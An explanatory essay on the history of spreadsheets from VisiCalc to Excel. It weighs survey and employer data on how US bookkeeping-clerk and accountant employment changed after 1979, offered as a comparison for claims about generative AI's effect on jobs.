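# What spreadsheets did to bookkeeping and accounting jobs, and what that says about generative AI

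## Bookkeeping and accounting before the electronic spreadsheet

An electronic spreadsheet is a program that displays a grid of rows and columns, lets the user link the numbers in it with formulas, and recalculates every dependent figure when one number changes. VisiCalc, the first such program for personal computers, went on sale in 1979. Over the following decades the United States lost bookkeeping clerks, who record and check a business's transactions, and gained accountants and financial analysts, who interpret the figures and use them to plan. Many people attribute both changes to cheaper calculation, which they say destroyed one kind of job and created another, and they now apply the same explanation to generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, code and figures on request.

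By 1979, machines had been doing much of the arithmetic in bookkeeping for decades, and most of what clerks did was not the kind of work a spreadsheet does. The usual account, in which clerks did sums by hand until the software arrived, is wrong.

### One sale through the books

Suppose that in 1975 a paint wholesaler sells $500 of paint to a hardware shop, which has thirty days to pay. A bookkeeping clerk enters the sale from the sales slip into the journal, the day-by-day list of transactions. Under double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction is recorded in at least two accounts, and the total on the left (debits) must equal the total on the right (credits). So the clerk debits $500 to accounts receivable, the money customers owe, and credits $500 to sales.

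The rule follows from the identity that what a firm owns equals what it owes plus what belongs to its owners (assets = liabilities + equity). The sale adds $500 to assets, as money the shop owes, and $500 to equity, as income. The paint leaving the warehouse reduces both by $300. Assets and equity each end up $200 higher, which is the gross profit on the sale.

Next the clerk posts the entry by copying the amounts from the journal into the ledger, which has a page for each account. Anyone can then look up what the hardware shop owes. When the shop pays, another pair of entries moves the $500 from receivables to cash. At the end of the month the clerk works out all the account balances and lists them in a trial balance. If total debits and total credits differ, there is a mistake that someone has to find.

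The totals in a trial balance can match even when the books contain errors. If a clerk posted the $500 to the wrong customer's page, or lost the slip altogether, the totals would still be equal. Much of the job therefore consisted of comparing the books with other documents, such as bank statements, suppliers' bills and delivery notes.

Then the accountant takes over. The truck has lost some value, the staff have earned wages that the firm has not yet paid, and the hardware shop may look unlikely to pay. Each of these requires an adjusting entry, and the amounts depend partly on judgment. The accountant uses the adjusted figures to prepare the income statement and the balance sheet, where the paint appears only as part of the totals for sales and cost of goods. The manager, who agreed to give the shop credit, later reads the statements to decide whether to keep doing so.

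Career guides describe much the same division of labor. According to Vault's guide, bookkeepers in small businesses sort and record the sales slips, bills and check stubs, while accountants set up the bookkeeping system and prepare the periodic summaries. The division varied with the size of the firm. A certified bookkeeper can keep a company's books through the adjusted trial balance, according to a federal careers handbook that Edinformatics reprints, and a small firm might see an outside accountant only at tax time. Entry requirements differed more sharply: accountants usually had a degree and often a professional license, whereas bookkeeping, as EBSCO notes, requires no formal qualification.

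### Planning on columnar paper

Accountants used the word "spreadsheet" long before spreadsheet software existed. *Excel-lence in Data Visualization* traces one of its earliest appearances, as "spread sheet", to a 1952 accountants' dictionary. It meant a large sheet of paper with columns. Averkamp, in *What is columnar?*, recalls that accountants kept pads preprinted with varying numbers of columns. In a budget, each row held a line item and each column a time period.

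The wholesaler's budget for the coming year has six rows: sales, cost of goods, gross profit, sales commission, rent and net profit. Cost and commission are fixed percentages of sales, and sales grow by 1 percent a month from January. If the sales manager decides that 2 percent is more realistic, every row except rent changes in each of the eleven months after January, and so do those rows' annual totals. Someone then has to erase sixty figures, recalculate them and write in the new ones. The BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything* explains that where one sheet fed another, a single change could mean hours of work with a pencil, a rubber and a calculator. The Journal of Accountancy, the profession's magazine, later described the process as "a slow, painful, manual job".

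Recalculation, which means reworking figures when an assumption changes, is different from bookkeeping. A clerk posted each sale to the ledger once, wrote another entry if the first was wrong, and did not go back through the ledger because somebody had changed an assumption. The BBC's account confuses the two tasks when it likens a business school lecturer, rubbing out and rewriting a grid of numbers on the blackboard, to accounting clerks working in their ledgers every day. The amount of recording work depends on how many transactions a firm has, while the amount of recalculation depends on how often someone wants to see the effect of a different assumption.

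The two kinds of work overlapped in places. O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, the federal task list for the job, includes compiling budget data alongside posting to ledgers, preparing bank deposits and computing tax deductions. Accountants also used columnar paper at the end of the month to lay out the trial balance and its adjustments. A faster way to fill in columns would therefore save a clerk some time, but probably not much, because most of the day went to slips, postings and reconciliations.

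Managers often left calculations to other people. In *A Spreadsheet Way of Knowledge* (Pocket), the journalist Steven Levy recounts that Harvard Business School teachers who heard the idea behind VisiCalc could not see why a manager would want to do a spreadsheet on a toy computer when companies had secretaries, accountants and a data processing department for that.

Some large companies had already moved their budgets onto mainframes, the room-sized computers of the period. The machine did the arithmetic quickly, but the structure of the budget was now in a program that only programmers could alter. Technically We Write's *A look back* (2025) reports that a manager who wanted to change the budget model might wait months for the new version. In the late 1960s, two engineers at Bell Canada, Rene Pardo and Remy Landau, set out to fix this with LANPAR, a program that let managers lay out their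 own budget forms, ten years before VisiCalc. So managers in 1978 needed a model they could change themselves more than they needed a fast calculator.

### The machines already in the office

Recording, meanwhile, had been mechanized several times. Early clerks learned the trade from a master bookkeeper and often rose into management, according to the Smithsonian's *Office Workers*. Between 1870 and 1930, employers brought in typewriters, adding machines and other devices and split the work into routine tasks. Rotella (1981), in *The Transformation of the American Office*, found that these changes closely coincided with women's entry into clerical jobs, and argued that the new methods led employers to hire more women. Over the same period, the number of clerical workers, including bookkeepers and accountants, grew from 74,000 to 3.7 million, and the share who were women rose from 2.5 to 53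 percent, according to figures collected in the Early Office Museum's *Early Clerical Workers*. By 1980, nine in ten bookkeepers and accounting clerks were women.

The federal *Occupational Classification System Manual* still lists the jobs of people who ran accounting machines. Billing machine operators prepared invoices and statements. Posting machine operators used bookkeeping machines to copy entries and do the related computations. The machine did the adding, but a person still entered each transaction. Punched cards automated more of the work. A keypunch operator typed each transaction onto a card as a pattern of holes, and tabulating machines sorted and totaled the cards. From the 1960s, mainframes took over the biggest and most regular jobs, especially payroll and billing. Once someone had punched in the hours, a payroll program multiplied them by wage rates, subtracted taxes and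 printed the checks.

These were expensive machines. US customers bought 1,790 mainframes in 1960 and 14,000 in 1973, a peak year, and each cost $250,000 or more. The figures come from an industry association by way of Hunt and Hunt (1986), in *Clerical Employment and Technological Change*, the most careful reconstruction of clerical jobs in this period. The two economists wanted to know whether the first computer revolution had left a mark on employment. Because the Census Bureau kept changing its occupational categories, they converted the counts from four censuses to the categories of 1970. Some of their results, in thousands of people employed:

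| Occupation | 1950 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeepers | 744 | 973 | 1,633 | 1,804 |
| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 66 | 113 | 166 | 218 |
| Billing clerks | 32 | 45 | 113 | 118 |
| Bookkeeping and billing machine operators | 27 | 54 | 67 | 37 |
| Tabulating machine operators | 10 | 27 | 9 | 3 |
| Keypunch operators | 75 | 169 | 290 | 382 |
| Computer and peripheral equipment operators | 1 | 2 | 125 | 392 |
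| All clerical workers | 6,876 | 9,575 | 13,856 | 19,119 |
| All employed people | 57,178 | 64,639 | 76,554 | 97,639 |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics examined what electronic computers were doing to clerical employment as early as 1958, in *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Officeworkers*. The number of clerical workers doubled over the two decades after 1960. Their share of all employment rose from 12 percent in 1950 to nearly 20 percent in 1980. *Computerization’s Impacts on Office Jobs and Salaries* (2022), a digest from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives a lower peak of about 17 percent for office and administrative support jobs. Most of the gap probably comes from cashiers, whom the 1980 census moved from clerical work to sales. On either definition, clerical work grew much faster than employment as a whole.

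The jobs that shrank were mostly those built around one machine. The number of tabulating machine operators nearly tripled in the 1950s, then almost disappeared as computers replaced their equipment. The same thing happened to operators of bookkeeping and billing machines about a decade later. Their losses were tiny compared with the gains in keypunching and computer operation, and the number of bookkeepers, whose work did not depend on one machine, grew throughout.

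### Why more machines went with more clerks

Economists often study how technology affects jobs by dividing each job into tasks. A task is a single activity, such as reconciling a bank statement or working out the tax to deduct from a paycheck. New technology usually takes over tasks before it removes whole jobs.

Exposure is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could do or speed up. Payroll clerks in 1960 were about as exposed to the mainframe as anyone in their office, because mainframes were good at multiplying hours by rates. Yet there were almost twice as many payroll clerks in 1980 as in 1960, so high exposure does not necessarily mean job loss.

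Displacement is a fall in the demand for workers because a machine or program does their tasks. It can happen without the firm firing anyone. Hunt and Hunt point out that if clerks quit faster than the machine makes them redundant, the firm can simply stop replacing them, and the loss falls on people who would have been hired later. A complement is a tool that makes the tasks people still do more valuable. A computer that prints the receivables list overnight can displace one worker while making it more worthwhile to employ another to call late payers and sort out disputed bills in the morning.

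The last factor is demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a billing machine cuts both the labor and the cost of each invoice by 10 percent. With a constant elasticity of 0.5, the office produces about 5 percent more invoices and needs about 5 percent fewer hours of work. With an elasticity of 2, it produces about 23 percent more invoices and needs about 11 percent more hours. Saving labor on each invoice increases the total labor spent on invoices only if the elasticity is above 1.

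Hunt and Hunt thought the demand for office output was highly elastic because it had expanded so much over 25 years of computing. They may be right, but the evidence is thin, and they noted that they knew of no formal estimate of the elasticity. A growing economy also produces more sales to record, and industries that employ many clerks can grow faster than the rest. Both would have added clerical jobs even if the cost of producing an invoice had never changed. Hunt and Hunt concluded elsewhere that, for the great majority of clerical occupations, they could not tell from the aggregate figures whether technology had significantly affected employment, or even in which direction.

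The census figures also contain errors. Households report their own occupations, and people tend to describe their jobs as more senior than they are, so household surveys show more accountants relative to bookkeepers than employers report. The conversion to 1970 categories is also based on samples, so small differences between decades mean little.

In the table, the number of bookkeepers grew by 68 percent in the 1960s but by only 10 percent in the 1970s, when total employment grew by 28 percent. Their share of all jobs fell from 2.1 to 1.8 percent. The Current Population Survey, the government's monthly household survey, shows faster growth, 22 percent between 1972 and 1980, but there too bookkeepers lagged behind clerical workers in general. The occupation was still growing when VisiCalc appeared, but its share of jobs had already begun to fall in a decade when hardly any office had a spreadsheet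 program.

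## How spreadsheets spread through offices, 1979 to the early 1990s

Dan Bricklin, a programmer who had helped design a word processor at the Digital Equipment Corporation, was a student at Harvard Business School in the spring of 1978 when he thought of the program that became VisiCalc. He has told the story in several ways. In the Harvard Gazette's *A vision of computing's future* (2012), he is watching a professor sketch a business model. In Levy (1984), he and his classmates have to project what would happen if one company bought another. At the Computer History Museum's *PC Software Workshop* (2004), he remembered a group exercise for which he ran down to the computer lab to write a small program. This took a long time, while a classmate with a programmable calculator had the answer right away. In all of these stories, people are trying to work out what would happen to a business under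 some assumption, not to keep its books.

Bricklin first imagined a calculator with a ball on its underside, like a mouse, and figures that floated in front of the user's eyes. Bob Frankston, a friend from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who did the programming, thought the decisive simplification was to put numbers in a fixed grid instead of placing them freely, so that every number had an address that a formula could refer to. Bricklin had a prototype by October 1978. Frankston wrote the product for the Apple II, an early personal computer, working at night because time on a shared mainframe cost only a dollar an hour then. Memory was so limited that he left out a 2,000-byte help feature.

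One of Bricklin's professors advised against the project because financial forecasting programs already existed. He sent Bricklin to Dan Fylstra, a recent Harvard graduate who sold software, to hear why real estate agents would not buy it. Fylstra became the publisher. He favored the Apple partly because independent computer shops were opening all over the country and could stock software for it, while Tandy controlled the distribution of its rival TRS-80. Peter Jennings's *VisiCalc 1979*, a recollection from the publisher's side, dates the first shipment to October 17, 1979, and puts sales by the end of the month at 1,293 copies.

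### Cells, formulas and recalculation

A spreadsheet consists of cells, the boxes where rows and columns cross. VisiCalc had 63 columns and 254 rows, and each cell could hold a label, a number or a formula. Frankston's *How a Spreadsheet Program Works* gives the example of a cost in cell B3 that equals 80 percent of the sales in B1 plus a fixed $5. The user types +B1*.8+5 into B3. If sales are 168, the cell shows 139.4. The program stores the formula as well as the result, so when the user changes sales to 100, the program recalculates the cost as 85.

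Frankston then calculates the profit on sales of 168 as 33.6. He should have got 28.6, but he subtracted the cost before adding the $5. VisiCalc would have used the current value of B3 and avoided the mistake.

In one simple method, the program goes down each column in turn and calculates every formula from the latest values. This fails if a formula refers to a cell the program has not reached yet, because the formula uses that cell's old value. One solution is to keep a list of which cells depend on which, and when a number changes, recalculate the cells that depend on it.

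The paint wholesaler's budget has 72 monthly figures and six annual totals. Suppose January sales are $50,000, goods cost 60 percent of sales, commission is 5 percent and rent is $6,000 a month. The user types these numbers into cells, along with a growth rate of 1 percent. February's sales are January's multiplied by one plus the growth rate, March's are February's multiplied by the same amount, and so on. Cost and commission depend on the month's sales, gross profit on sales and cost, and net profit on gross profit, commission and rent. So December's net profit depends on the growth rate through eleven months of sales. The sales manager now wants to see 2 percent (figures in dollars, rounded):

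| | January | December at 1% | December at 2% | Year at 1% | Year at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 50,000 | 55,783 | 62,169 | 634,125 | 670,604 |
| Cost of goods | 30,000 | 33,470 | 37,301 | 380,475 | 402,363 |
| Gross profit | 20,000 | 22,313 | 24,867 | 253,650 | 268,242 |
| Commission | 2,500 | 2,789 | 3,108 | 31,706 | 33,530 |
| Rent | 6,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 | 72,000 | 72,000 |
| Net profit | 11,500 | 13,524 | 15,759 | 149,944 | 162,712 |

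On paper, recalculating the sixty figures that change takes half an hour at half a minute each, not counting the time to check them, and a mistake in March's sales carries through to every later month. In a spreadsheet, the user replaces .01 with .02 in one cell and waits a few seconds.

For a plan this small, setting up the first version in a spreadsheet might take as long as doing the sums with a calculator, because someone still has to type in the numbers and build the formulas. The spreadsheet saves time from the second version on, and the saving grows with each new version. Testing ten growth rates takes ten entries on the screen instead of hundreds of figures on paper. Spreadsheets were therefore most useful to people who often changed their assumptions, and of little use to someone who had to add up a column once.

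In *The Spreadsheet*, Winograd (1996) links accountants' dependence on programmers in the mainframe era to how mainframe programs kept rules separate from numbers. VisiCalc put both in the same grid, and the person who wanted the answer could change either.

### From VisiCalc to Excel

By 1984 VisiCalc had sold more than 700,000 copies, according to Levy. It also had many imitators. A 1982 magazine survey, cited by the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis in *Major Markets*, listed eighteen spreadsheet programs, with VisiCalc at $250.

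The program that displaced VisiCalc came from Mitch Kapor, who had earlier written a program that drew charts from VisiCalc files. In a note printed with Frankston's article, Kapor recalls that users had to save their figures in a special file and change disks to make a chart, and had to go back to VisiCalc and start again to correct a number. Kapor's company, Lotus, combined a spreadsheet, charts and a simple database in one program for the new IBM PC. The program, Lotus 1-2-3, also offered macros, short programs that let a user automate a series of steps. It went on sale in January 1983 at $495, twice VisiCalc's price, and by October it was outselling VisiCalc. Lotus took in $53 million in 1983 and $156 million in 1984, according to *A Brief History of Spreadsheets*.

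Meanwhile, VisiCalc's creators and its publisher were fighting each other in court. The Wall Street Journal (2019) suggests the dispute is partly why they failed to profit from the spread of IBM-compatible computers. In 1985 Lotus bought Bricklin and Frankston's company and discontinued VisiCalc.

Lotus kept its lead for much longer. Microsoft released Excel for the Apple Macintosh in 1985 and for IBM-compatible computers in late 1987. Many reviewers immediately thought it the best spreadsheet available, but it was slow and needed Windows, which few people used before 1990. Companies also did not want to replace their 1-2-3 macros. Korn Ferry Briefings, a consultancy's magazine, puts 1-2-3's share of a $500 million market in 1988 at 70 percent. That may be a little high, since the largest share for any product in *Product Strategies for Packaged Software* (Mayo and Young, 1993), which has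 data for 1985 to 1992, is 62 percent. Excel overtook 1-2-3 in *PC World*'s reader rankings by 1992.

The average list price of the spreadsheet programs in Mayo and Young's sample rose from $240 in 1985 to $418 in 1992, but the programs could do much more by then. After estimating what each feature added to the price, Mayo and Young found that the price of a program of constant quality fell by 10.4 percent a year after inflation, or by more than half over the seven years. The steepest fall in what buyers actually paid came later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that by 1997 vendors received only about $50 for a typical copy, over 80 percent less than in 1988, as more people bought upgrades or got a spreadsheet as part of an office suite.

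For most of the 1980s, though, the program cost less than the computer needed to run it. Levy puts the price of a suitable personal computer at about $3,000 in 1984. That was still a tiny fraction of the price of a mainframe, and a department head could often buy a personal computer without asking the data processing department.

### What early users believed

Levy's article is the best contemporary account of what people thought they had gained from spreadsheets, though it relies heavily on enthusiasts and their own estimates. Don Jackson, a certified public accountant in Cincinnati with 40 to 50 clients, mostly small businesses, told Levy that work that used to take twenty hours now took fifteen minutes. Jackson was describing jobs in which a client would ask what happened if the interest rate went from 15 to 18 percent. Before spreadsheets, he had to redo the whole sheet to answer, and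 an employee had to check each figure. An eightyfold saving is plausible for that kind of work, but it can't be generalized to everything an accountant did in a week.

At first, the people paying for the work did not always benefit. Levy heard of an accountant who finished a rush job in an hour or two, left it on his desk for two days, then sent it by courier and was praised for working overtime.

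The chance to ask "what if?" excited users most. A House Armed Services Committee staff member said that before the spreadsheet there had barely been time to work out the totals, but now he could see what happened if the government ordered fewer tanks. A California real estate investor negotiating a lease that combined a fixed rent with a share of profits found a point at which accepting a higher rent would reduce his total payment. His landlord, who had no spreadsheet, did not know this. Companies that had updated their figures once a quarter began updating them monthly, weekly or even daily.

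Executives could also work out numbers themselves instead of relying on specialists. At Connecticut Mutual, an insurance company, the chief financial officer had trouble getting information from his experts. He took home an Apple and a copy of VisiCalc for the weekend, and on Monday he showed them how he had worked it out himself. The following week, the experts came to learn VisiCalc. In this story, the spreadsheet threatened the specialists' control over information more than it threatened anyone's job.

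Frankston saw a drawback in the new habit. He told Levy that people who would once have guessed now felt obliged to run the numbers, and that anyone who objected to a plan but couldn't say exactly why was at a disadvantage against someone with a spreadsheet.

### Models mistaken for reality

Levy worried most that users would forget that the business on the screen was imaginary. He knew of a company that had lost millions through errors in a spreadsheet model, but a model could also mislead users when every formula was correct.

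In his example, a widget company plans to raise its prices by 5 percent and has to assume how many sales it will lose. If unit sales drop by 6 percent, revenue falls by about 1 percent. If someone who wants a loan enters a drop of 1 percent instead, revenue rises by about 4 percent. The program calculates both results equally precisely. Kapor pointed out that a reader of the finished sheet could not see the rules behind it unless somebody explained them. He knew of a venture capital firm that assumed people manipulated their spreadsheets and used its own model to correct for it.

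This kind of manipulation was older than the personal computer. Levy retells how David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, got a mainframe forecast of unprecedented deficits and changed the economic assumptions until the deficits looked manageable. The spreadsheet let anyone with a few thousand dollars do the same. David Nimmons, in another note that accompanies Frankston's article, blamed American business culture. He claimed that filing and retrieval programs mattered more than spreadsheets in Europe and Japan because companies there cared more about facts than projections.

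Omissions from a spreadsheet were harder to detect than optimistic assumptions. A restaurant owner named Maxwell ran fifteen scenarios to decide whether to renovate, and found that even in the best case he would earn nearly as much from a money market fund as from staying in business. He dropped the renovation but kept the restaurant because he liked running it, which the spreadsheet had not taken into account. Levy thought a corporate executive would find it much harder to disregard the numbers. He may have been right, but he had only anecdotes. They show that informed people were worried in 1984, but not how often spreadsheet models misled their users.

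### Planning in spreadsheets, records in other programs

Early government surveys measured computer use but not spreadsheet use. *Computer Use in the United States* (Kominski 1988) reports from the household survey that 24.6 percent of employed adults, or 24.2 million people, used a computer at work in October 1984. The share reached 37 percent in 1989, according to census results in Tech Monitor. These figures cover every kind of computer use, so they set an upper limit on spreadsheet use. Levy expected Americans to buy more than a million spreadsheet programs in 1984, about one for every hundred workers. Spreadsheets can therefore hardly have had much of their eventual effect on employment before the mid-1980s.

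By the early 1990s, spreadsheets were ordinary office equipment. In Mayo and Young's data, one product had an installed base of 10.1 million copies, and all the programs that could read and write 1-2-3 files totaled 16.9 million copies.

Most early buyers used spreadsheets for planning. Bricklin called his customers "the money people", and Frankston wrote that he and Bricklin had designed VisiCalc for financial planners. Jennings visited Tandy before VisiCalc was available for the company's own computers and found that managers had bought Apples for their desks specifically to do budgeting and planning. Bricklin did not keep his own company's books in VisiCalc. He told the Computer History Museum workshop that for the first year or two he had to write a separate accounting system, which produced the company's checks.

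Spreadsheets suited planning better than bookkeeping. A planner wants to overwrite January's sales and see the figures that depend on them change. In a ledger, overwriting an entry would erase the record of the old figure, and nothing in an ordinary grid forces debits to equal credits. A firm that wanted to computerize its journal and ledger needed a program that kept each entry and posted it to the right accounts, and such accounting packages developed alongside the spreadsheet.

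The separation was never complete. Levy mentions people who used spreadsheets to check inventory daily or to see who had paid their bills, and some small firms probably kept simple books in them. But even in the late 1990s, when Excel could hold 65,000 rows, *The Power of Spreadsheets* (Lacher 1997) described accountants moving data between spreadsheets and accounting programs. In one example, a spreadsheet takes in sales figures, calculates each salesperson's commission and sends the results to an accounting program.

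In October 1993, 45.8 percent of workers used a computer on the job, according to household survey data in the National Center for Education Statistics' *Digest of Education Statistics* (1996). Of those 51.1 million people, 36 percent used it for analysis or spreadsheets and 45 percent for bookkeeping, invoicing and inventory, and many did both. About 39 percent of all executives and managers used a computer for spreadsheets or analysis, compared with 21 percent of all clerical workers. For bookkeeping, invoicing and inventory, the share was about 39 percent in both groups. The clerical group includes secretaries and many others who did no bookkeeping, so the share of bookkeeping clerks who used a computer to keep records was probably considerably higher.

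## How many clerks and accountants there were, from 1980 to 2022

The most widely quoted numbers about spreadsheets and jobs are that the United States lost 400,000 bookkeeping clerks and gained 600,000 accountants after 1980. Writers usually credit them to Planet Money, an economics program from National Public Radio (NPR), and use them to argue that a technology can destroy one kind of job and create more of another. Both numbers are roughly right in surveys that ask people their occupation, but employers reported much smaller changes, at least through the 1990s. Because the American workforce grew by more than half over the period, the raw numbers also understate how far clerks fell as a share of all workers and overstate how much accountants rose.

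### Where the popular numbers come from

The sources go back to early 2015, when Goldstein (2015), in *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business*, told NPR's listeners that software had replaced lots of bookkeepers and accounting clerks, while the number of jobs for accountants had, surprisingly, gone up. He gave no figures. *Episode 606* (Kestenbaum and Goldstein, 2015), the web page for the Planet Money podcast on the same subject, also gives no figures, and it names no source of data.

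The economist Tim Harford spread the figures for jobs lost and gained. In a Financial Times column quoted in *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, he reported Planet Money's conclusion that 400,000 jobs for bookkeepers and accounting clerks disappeared in the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch, while 600,000 appeared for other kinds of accountant. That period ends in 2014, whereas Harford's BBC version runs from 1980 to "today". Presumably the podcast itself gave the figures, and its makers probably took them from the census or the household survey, since employers' reports show nothing like 600,000 extra accountants by 2000.

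*"This time, it's different" doesn't just apply to financial crises* (2026), a blog post that reprints an opinion piece from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), gives one of the more extreme retellings, in which the number of accountants quadrupled in the forty years after VisiCalc.

### Asking people what they do

Interviewers for the Current Population Survey ask households every month about people's main jobs, and coders assign each answer to an occupation. From 1983 through the end of the century, the survey used the occupational categories of the 1980 census with small changes, so its figures for those years are reasonably comparable.

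In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) matched occupations between the 1980 census and the Census Bureau's large household survey of 2018. They estimate that the number of bookkeeping clerks fell 31 percent, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million. The table shows their two estimates alongside three years of the monthly survey, with people in thousands and shares as percentages of everyone in work.

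| Year | Source for clerks | Clerks | Accountants | All employed | Clerks' share | Accountants' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | Census | 1,620 | – | 97,639 | 1.66 | – |
| 1983 | Monthly survey | 1,970 | 1,105 | 100,834 | 1.95 | 1.10 |
| 1988 | Monthly survey | 1,970 | 1,329 | 114,968 | 1.71 | 1.16 |
| 1999 | Monthly survey | 1,691 | 1,658 | 133,488 | 1.27 | 1.24 |
| 2018 | Census Bureau survey | 1,110 | about 1,940 | about 156,000 | 0.71 | 1.2 |

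The figures for 1999 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic origin*. The last figure for accountants is secondhand. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites a Bloomberg analysis of the Bureau's data that found 1.6 million accountants shortly after the pandemic, 340,000 fewer than five years before, which implies about 1.94 million in the late 2010s.

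The apparent gain of 350,000 clerks between 1980 and 1983 probably comes mostly from a change of data source. Estimates from the 1980 census also differ, with 1.80 million bookkeepers in Hunt and Hunt's conversion and 1.62 million in Autor and Thompson. Any measure of the change since 1980 is therefore uncertain by nearly 200,000 people, about half the loss that Planet Money reported.

For 1999 to 2018, the most useful yearly series covers only clerks who work full time for an employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed full time* (2026) puts their number at 1,112,000 in 2000, 842,000 in 2010 and 657,000 in 2019. The series leaves out self-employed bookkeepers and part-timers, who made up about a quarter of all clerks in 2002. It also fluctuates because it is estimated from a sample. For example, it rose by 49,000 in 2006 and fell by the same amount in 2007. But the 41 percent drop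 from 2000 to 2019 is far too large to be sampling noise.

The number of full-time clerks then began to rise, reaching 741,000 in 2020, when millions of Americans lost their jobs, and 818,000 in 2022, 25 percent more than in 2019. The survey introduced new occupational codes in January 2020, which may explain part of the increase. The number of accountants fell over roughly the same years. If coders began classifying some self-described accountants as clerks, that would explain both changes. This is only a guess, though, and a real shortage of accountants would also explain the fall in their number.

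### When the number of clerks peaked

The household survey counted 1,970,000 clerks in 1983 and the same number in 1988. Bookkeepers did not disappear as soon as spreadsheets arrived in the early 1980s, though the story is often told that way. Between 1983 and 1988, Lotus 1-2-3 displaced VisiCalc and the personal computer became normal office equipment. Total employment grew by 14 percent over the same years, so clerks' share of the workforce fell from 1.95 to 1.71 percent, but their share had also fallen in the 1970s, before spreadsheets.

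The survey counted 279,000 fewer clerks in 1999 than in 1988. The number of clerks therefore peaked between 1983 and the late 1990s, most likely in the second half of the 1980s. It could also have peaked in the early 1990s, since the total decline by 1999 was only 14 percent.

Employers' reports show the serious decline starting even later. *Evaluating the BLS 1988–2000 employment projections* (Alpert and Auyer, 2003) lists the Bureau's counts of clerk jobs as 2,252,000 in 1988 and 2,125,000 in 2000. The official figure was about 2 million in 2002, and the government's career handbook lists more than 2.1 million in 2006. The Bureau revised its categories around 2000, so the later figures are not exactly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, employers had nearly as many clerk jobs in 2006, 27 years after VisiCalc went on sale, as in 1988, when Lotus dominated the market.

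The decline was also faster after 2000. In the household survey, the number of clerks fell by about 1.4 percent a year from 1988 to 1999. The number of full-time clerks fell by about 2.7 percent a year from 2000 to 2019, with the steepest fall between 2001 and 2003, when 155,000 of those jobs, or about one in seven, disappeared. The two series cover different groups, so the comparison is rough, but only a large shift from full-time to part-time work would reverse the result.

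Spreadsheets may have contributed to the decline in clerks even though it came late, because firms can take a long time to reorganize around a new tool. But the delay rules out the simple explanation that spreadsheets replaced clerks as soon as they arrived. It also means that every other change in office technology since 1979 had time to contribute.

### Why employers report more clerks

About 1.17 million people worked as bookkeeping clerks in 2024, according to Data USA's *Bookkeeping, accounting, & auditing clerks*, which draws on census data. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports about 1.5 million clerk jobs for 2025. A similar gap has existed for decades, so comparing a starting figure from one source with an end figure from the other gives a meaningless result.

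The usual explanation is that one source counts people and the other counts jobs. Employer-based figures include someone with two jobs twice, while household figures exclude second jobs (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 1995). If a bookkeeper works three days a week at a paint wholesaler and two at a hardware shop, both employers report a clerk, but the household survey counts one person. If a schoolteacher does the wholesaler's invoices on Saturdays, the wholesaler reports a clerk, but the household survey records her only as a teacher.

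The government's payroll survey leaves out the self-employed, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2003), so it misses a bookkeeper who runs her own business and has ten clients. For its full count of jobs by occupation, the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes employees from employers' reports and adds the self-employed from the household survey.

Double counting alone does not get very far. In 1988 the Bureau counted 118.1 million jobs in the whole economy and the household survey found 115.0 million people in work, a difference of less than 3 percent. For clerks the difference was 14 percent. Bookkeeping is easy to divide among several small firms, so clerks may well have held more second jobs than most people. But for accountants the difference has the opposite sign, and no amount of moonlighting can produce fewer jobs than people. The next table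 shows both occupations in both sources, in thousands:

| | People, 1988 | People, 1999 | Jobs, 1988 | Jobs, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 1,970 | 1,691 | 2,252 | 2,125 |
| Accountants | 1,329 | 1,658 | 963 | 1,089 |
| Both occupations | 3,299 | 3,349 | 3,215 | 3,214 |
| All employment | 114,968 | 133,488 | 118,104 | 143,786 |

The two sources give similar totals for clerks and accountants combined. Both totals are a little over three million people or jobs, and in 1988 they are within 3 percent of each other. The sources differ mainly in how they split the total between the two occupations. The household survey shows nearly one accountant for every clerk by 1999, while employers' figures for 2000 show one for every two clerks.

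The most likely reason is that people inflate job titles in household surveys, as Hunt and Hunt noticed. Someone who processes invoices may tell an interviewer that she works in accounting, or her husband may answer for her and call her an accountant. Employers, by contrast, have to choose between written definitions of the two occupations when they fill in a government form.

Some of the accountants missing from the employers' count may have had the title of financial manager at work, though. In 1988 employers reported 673,000 financial managers, while the household survey found only 502,000. Different job titles can't explain the later gap, because by the end of the 1990s the two counts of financial managers were close, at 724,000 and 753,000, while the gap for accountants had grown from 366,000 to 569,000.

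The choice of source also changes how fast the work appears to have moved from clerks to accountants. Between 1988 and 1999, the household survey shows 279,000 fewer clerks and 329,000 more accountants. Between 1988 and 2000, employers reported 127,000 fewer clerk jobs and 126,000 more accountant jobs. More than half of the accountants added in the household survey in the 1990s may have been people doing much the same work as before under a better title. It is equally possible that employers were slow to update their job titles. Neither source can settle this, because neither records what work these people did.

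Both measures show that accounting work as a whole stopped growing in the 1990s. The combined number of clerks and accountants hardly changed, while total employment rose by a sixth or more.

### When the categories change

Even within one source, the count for an occupation can change because statisticians have redefined it. The category for bookkeeping clerks has never included everyone who keeps financial records. In its employer survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts payroll and timekeeping clerks separately. The household survey of the 1980s and 1990s grouped bookkeeping clerks with payroll, billing and cost clerks under "financial records processing". That group had 2.46 million members in 1983, almost half a million more than bookkeeping clerks alone. By 1999 it had shrunk by 11 percent, compared with 14 percent for bookkeeping clerks.

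The most misleading break in the data for this occupation is around 2000, when the employer survey had moved to a new standard classification. On a like-for-like basis, the number of clerks fell from 2,252,000 in 1988 to 2,125,000 in 2000, a loss of 127,000 jobs, or 6 percent. The 2000 figure is Alpert and Auyer's, which uses the older categories and includes the self-employed. *2000 National Occupational Employment and Wage Estimates* uses the new classification, leaves out the self-employed, and has 1,663,530 clerks for the same year. Comparing that number with the 1988 figure would wrongly suggest a loss of almost 590,000 jobs, or 26 percent.

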